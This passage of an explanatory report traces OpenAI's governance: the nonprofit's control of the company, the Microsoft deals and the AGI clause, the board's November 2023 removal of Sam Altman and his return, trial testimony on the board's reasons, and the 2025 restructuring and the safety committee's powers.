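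*Not for Private Gain* goes further, arguing that control of a leading AI company was the nonprofit's most valuable means of pursuing its purpose and that no sum of money could replace it. The letter relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which Delaware's highest court held that those who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. The certificate does not quite support the claim that control is irreplaceable, since it names a result and leaves the means to the directors. But the letter is right that "AGI benefits all of humanity" is a much narrower purpose than charity in general, so a nonprofit that gave up control to fund good works would need to justify the decision by more than the size of its grants.

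By 2023 the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through several companies, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. A holding company combined the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and held most of OpenAI Global. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global. Fortune (2023) reported in January that the nonprofit's board still controlled both the company and its intellectual property.

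### Microsoft and the AGI clause

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. But it soon changed course, and in 2020 it opened a test version of its API, a service that lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

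Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board before the crisis, but the three deals gave it other rights. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports from Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to commercialise OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could sell it too. Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and it had the right to participate in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. Participation is weaker than a veto, so this did not remove the board's final authority. Still, these rights are hard to reconcile with the view that investors were near-donors who had no say.

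The nonprofit's right to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI gave it power over Microsoft, whose licence covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's 2023 description of its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, left the decision to the board, using the Charter's definition of AGI. Altman told the Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". In a 2023 column that Willison quotes, Levine imagined that the board would then pay the investors their capped return, and that they would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to those terms.

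The AGI clause was powerful but useless for most purposes. Microsoft kept its licence until AGI arrived, so the board could not use the clause to slow a risky product that fell short of AGI or to bargain over a smaller disagreement. Declaring AGI would also have meant disputing the Charter's vague definition with a partner that had billions of dollars at stake. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* relays a report that the two companies had tied AGI to profits. If that was the contractual test, the directors could not have ended the licence just by judging that a system met the Charter's definition.

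OpenAI has since given up the clause in negotiations with Microsoft. Its 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI. Under a 2026 amendment, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

### What the nonprofit controlled, and what it needed from others

In 2023 the nonprofit's board had the legal power to appoint and dismiss the company's chief executive, overrule a product launch, refuse a payout, and reinvest every dollar of profit, all without the investors' approval. The 2020 tax return describes three parts of this arrangement as safeguards for the charity's tax exemption: control through the general partner, priority for charitable purposes over profit, and a ban on company activities that would put the exemption at risk.

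The board had much less hold over what kept the company running.

OpenAI trained all its models on Microsoft's Azure, its exclusive cloud provider. Much of Microsoft's 2023 investment came as computing rather than cash, according to Fortune (2023). Thurrott argues that OpenAI had few alternatives, since only Amazon and Google could also supply computing on that scale. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for each company, and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by diverting resources from its own AI teams. This gave Microsoft a reason to stay with OpenAI and a strong reason to care who ran it.

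The nonprofit had total assets of $22.7 million at the end of 2023, according to the OpenAI Foundation's tax return for the following year. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion, more than 500 times as much. If investors had stopped funding the company, the nonprofit could not have kept it going for long. The nonprofit also had little money to check what the company told it, and in 2020 it had no written whistleblower policy. In 2025, *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to make sure that the board had its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management.

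When OpenAI argued for a new structure in late 2024, it complained that the old one did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit". The complaint is fair about philanthropy, but the nonprofit was also poorly equipped for control. Eight directors, and later fewer, who were part-time or had conflicts of interest, had to supervise a fast-growing company mostly through information from its managers.

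The researchers worked for the company, and their chance of becoming rich depended on its units. The Aestas agreement could make leaving expensive, with units that vested over four years and a release of claims to sign, but it could not make anyone stay. A rival with enough money could offer to replace what researchers lost by leaving, and so acquire much of OpenAI's ability to build AI without buying the company or getting the nonprofit's consent.

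## The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and what followed

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Four days later they agreed to reinstate him as chief executive, and three of the four gave up their seats.

### The power to dismiss

The directors did not need a reason to remove Altman. Under the bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI filed with California the following year, the directors were also the corporation's only members, and members could remove a director "with or without cause". The board could also remove an officer with or without cause.

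Members could also act in writing, without a meeting or notice, if enough of them signed to win a vote at a full meeting, which meant four on a board of six. The board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing. So four directors, acting as members, could remove the other two and then, as the whole remaining board, dismiss the chief executive without warning anybody.

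These exact rules may no longer have applied in 2023. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published days after the removal, cites the 2016 bylaws as current. But those bylaws allowed at most seven directors, and OpenAI had eight in March 2019, so by then the directors had either amended the bylaws or broken them. The certificate of incorporation also states that the corporation has no members, which contradicts the bylaws. The board probably still had the power to dismiss Altman, since OpenAI's later review found that it had acted within its "broad discretion".

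According to a WIRED article that AIPressRoom reposted, three directors had left earlier in 2023: Hoffman in January, Zilis in March and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, in July. Of the six who remained, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were company employees, while D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were not. Altman had described the board to the Senate in May as "majority independent", but employees now held half the seats.

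Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified on 1 October 2025 that it had not been feasible until the departures left a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). The three outside directors could not outvote the three insiders, so they needed Sutskever's vote.

### From 17 November to the return

The four voted on a Friday. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, they dismissed Altman at a surprise meeting that excluded Brockman, then removed Brockman from the board at another meeting minutes later. OpenAI (2023) said in its public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors in their work. The statement gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman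 was supposed to stay in his job, but he left too.

In the days that followed, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that November 2023 was "definitely" not one of them.

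That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the merger and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

By Monday 20 November the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever had changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. It also promised jobs to the rest of OpenAI's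 staff.

PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reports that OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November. OpenAI formally reinstated him on 29 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

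Altman returned without a board seat, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. He told staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers, in a message he and Taylor published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. He also thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return had failed. In December OpenAI issued guidelines under which the board could still overrule him, though Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* calls the new board "a lot friendlier" to him.

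### The reasons given under oath

The sworn testimony suggests that the directors removed Altman because they did not believe they could rely on what he told them. Early press reports had suggested a broader dispute over safety. Fortune relayed a New York Times report that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing technology to market too quickly, and The Economist suspected that the directors saw too little concern for safety.

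Toner testified by video in May 2026 that the process that led to Altman's removal began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. She told the jury, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her answer more fully, including complaints from two senior managers and "his manipulation of board processes".

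Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she learned of from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She was not surprised, because the board often went uninformed, but she took not being told as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Zilis, who was a director at the time and now works for Musk's company Neuralink, gave similar evidence, saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the launch happened without any communication with the directors. The launch came a year before the dismissal, so it was at most part of the pattern.

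McCauley's testimony was similar to Toner's. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she spoke of "repeated crisis events" and of lies, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She thought the nonprofit structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and she worried about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

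Murati, whom the board had picked as interim leader, testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

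Murati was also the main source of the evidence for Altman's removal. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it as a disappearing email. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

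One passage of the memo did concern safety. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about putting GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's safety review. Sutskever heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also did not speak to several other people whose experiences he described, because it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

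Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government.

In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale finished the review that the new board had promised. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary. According to that summary, the removal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement was accurate. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor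 told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

This summary calls for caution because the committee that hired WilmerHale consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. But Toner and McCauley had no reason to protect Altman, and their testimony agrees with WilmerHale's account on the main point.

Safety therefore mattered only indirectly in Altman's removal. The directors were not trying to stop a dangerous system, but directors who cannot trust their chief executive cannot check his safety claims either. Sutskever made a similar connection at the trial. According to Republic World, he testified that Altman's behavior did not help with "any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among such goals.

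### Why the board lost

In June 2023 Altman had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes this alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's reply, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

The most developed version of Ord's view is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. It argues that OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders but had given valuable stakes to "superstakeholders", parties who were more dangerous to the mission than shareholders are. Employees supplied scarce skills and Microsoft supplied computing power, so either could cripple OpenAI by withdrawing, and both stood to profit from its growth. A sale of employees' shares that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from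 $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of such sales and considering writing the company's equity down to zero.

The chapter acknowledges that its account of the events is partly speculation. Money was not everyone's motive. Sutskever also held equity, but he testified that he had not worried about losing it, and said he switched sides to keep the company from being destroyed. But the argument requires only that OpenAI's employees, whatever their motives, could leave together and that another company was ready to hire them. Both were true by Monday.

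Others blame the directors' conduct. Some trial witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice, but the experts in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". His memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but he recalled no discussion of doing so. The board would have been in a much better position if it had checked the evidence, secured Murati's support and given the staff one concrete example.

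But some of these mistakes are hard to separate from the structure. As part-timers, the directors depended on the company's managers for information, and they had reasons to act secretly and quickly. Sutskever testified that after Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that at one point he supported the idea. Her departure would have left three insiders and two outsiders. No testimony establishes that this is why the directors hurried, but if they had consulted widely, they might have lost their majority before they could vote.

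OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, but the directors still lost. This is good evidence that the nonprofit's legal control depended on the consent of people who were free to leave. The directors' poor preparation probably explains why the revolt was so fast and so nearly unanimous. It is unclear whether a well-documented dismissal would have succeeded, but enough of the staff would still have had to accept it.

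### The plan to separate charity from control

The review led directly to changes at the nonprofit. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a board committee for the mission.

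Nine months later the board proposed a much larger change. Under the plan that OpenAI (2024) published on 27 December, the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The plan would have made the nonprofit rich but left it with only a minority shareholder's power over AI.

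Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, when news of a conversion first came out. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It was still unclear what control would mean. In its follow-up letter that month, Not for Private Gain cited reporting that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the new company's directors.

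The attorneys general settled that on 28 October. Among the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before:

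| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appointing and removing directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
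| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | $25 billion for health and for AI resilience |

The nonprofit thus kept a good deal of control and became very wealthy, but its board could no longer dismiss the chief executive directly, as it had in 2023. If the company's directors opposed a dismissal, the nonprofit would have to replace them first. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the directors they replaced would mostly have been themselves. Jennings required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who did not sit on the company's board.

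Much of the link between these developments and November 2023 is inference. OpenAI said it proposed the 2024 plan because it needed capital. The company history in the same announcement goes from ChatGPT in 2022 to new reasoning models in 2024 without mentioning Altman's removal. OpenAI did complain that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of those who would finance the mission. Investors who had watched the 2023 crisis had reason to agree, but they would probably have wanted ordinary shares even without it.

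The nonprofit's power over directors is also hard to trace to Altman's removal in 2023. Jennings did not cite the removal when she announced her conditions. *Not For Private Gain* points to another possible origin, citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers in February 2025 to fend off a takeover. Musk had just offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

### The verdict and the safety committee

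Musk's lawyers spent hours of the 2026 trial on Altman's removal, but the jury did not have to decide what it meant. The nine jurors took less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found that Musk had missed the filing deadline, which was three years for breach of charitable trust. He had argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft invested in 2023. OpenAI replied that he could have sued over the for-profit company created in 2019. The jury was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, said he would appeal.

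This left some serious evidence without a ruling. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Their exchange did not settle whether money can make up for the nonprofit's lost control.

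The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee holds much of the control that remains. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a director. These formal powers over a particular release are stronger than any in the 2016 bylaws, which did not mention releases.

Not For Private Gain considered it unclear whether the committee would use them effectively. It argued that part-time directors could not oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. It also saw a problem with the nonprofit's warrant, which pays out only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years and so rewards speed. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, gave indirect evidence on the same question in 2026, when she testified that OpenAI had dissolved her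 AGI preparation team in 2024 and that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work.

If the committee refused to approve a model, that would be strong evidence of its independence. Its approvals are very little evidence either way, because outsiders could not distinguish a committee that examined every model and found it safe from one that approved whatever the company sent it. Part of the committee's remit is in an unpublished document from September 2024, and the conditions that Jennings announced do not require it to publish its decisions.
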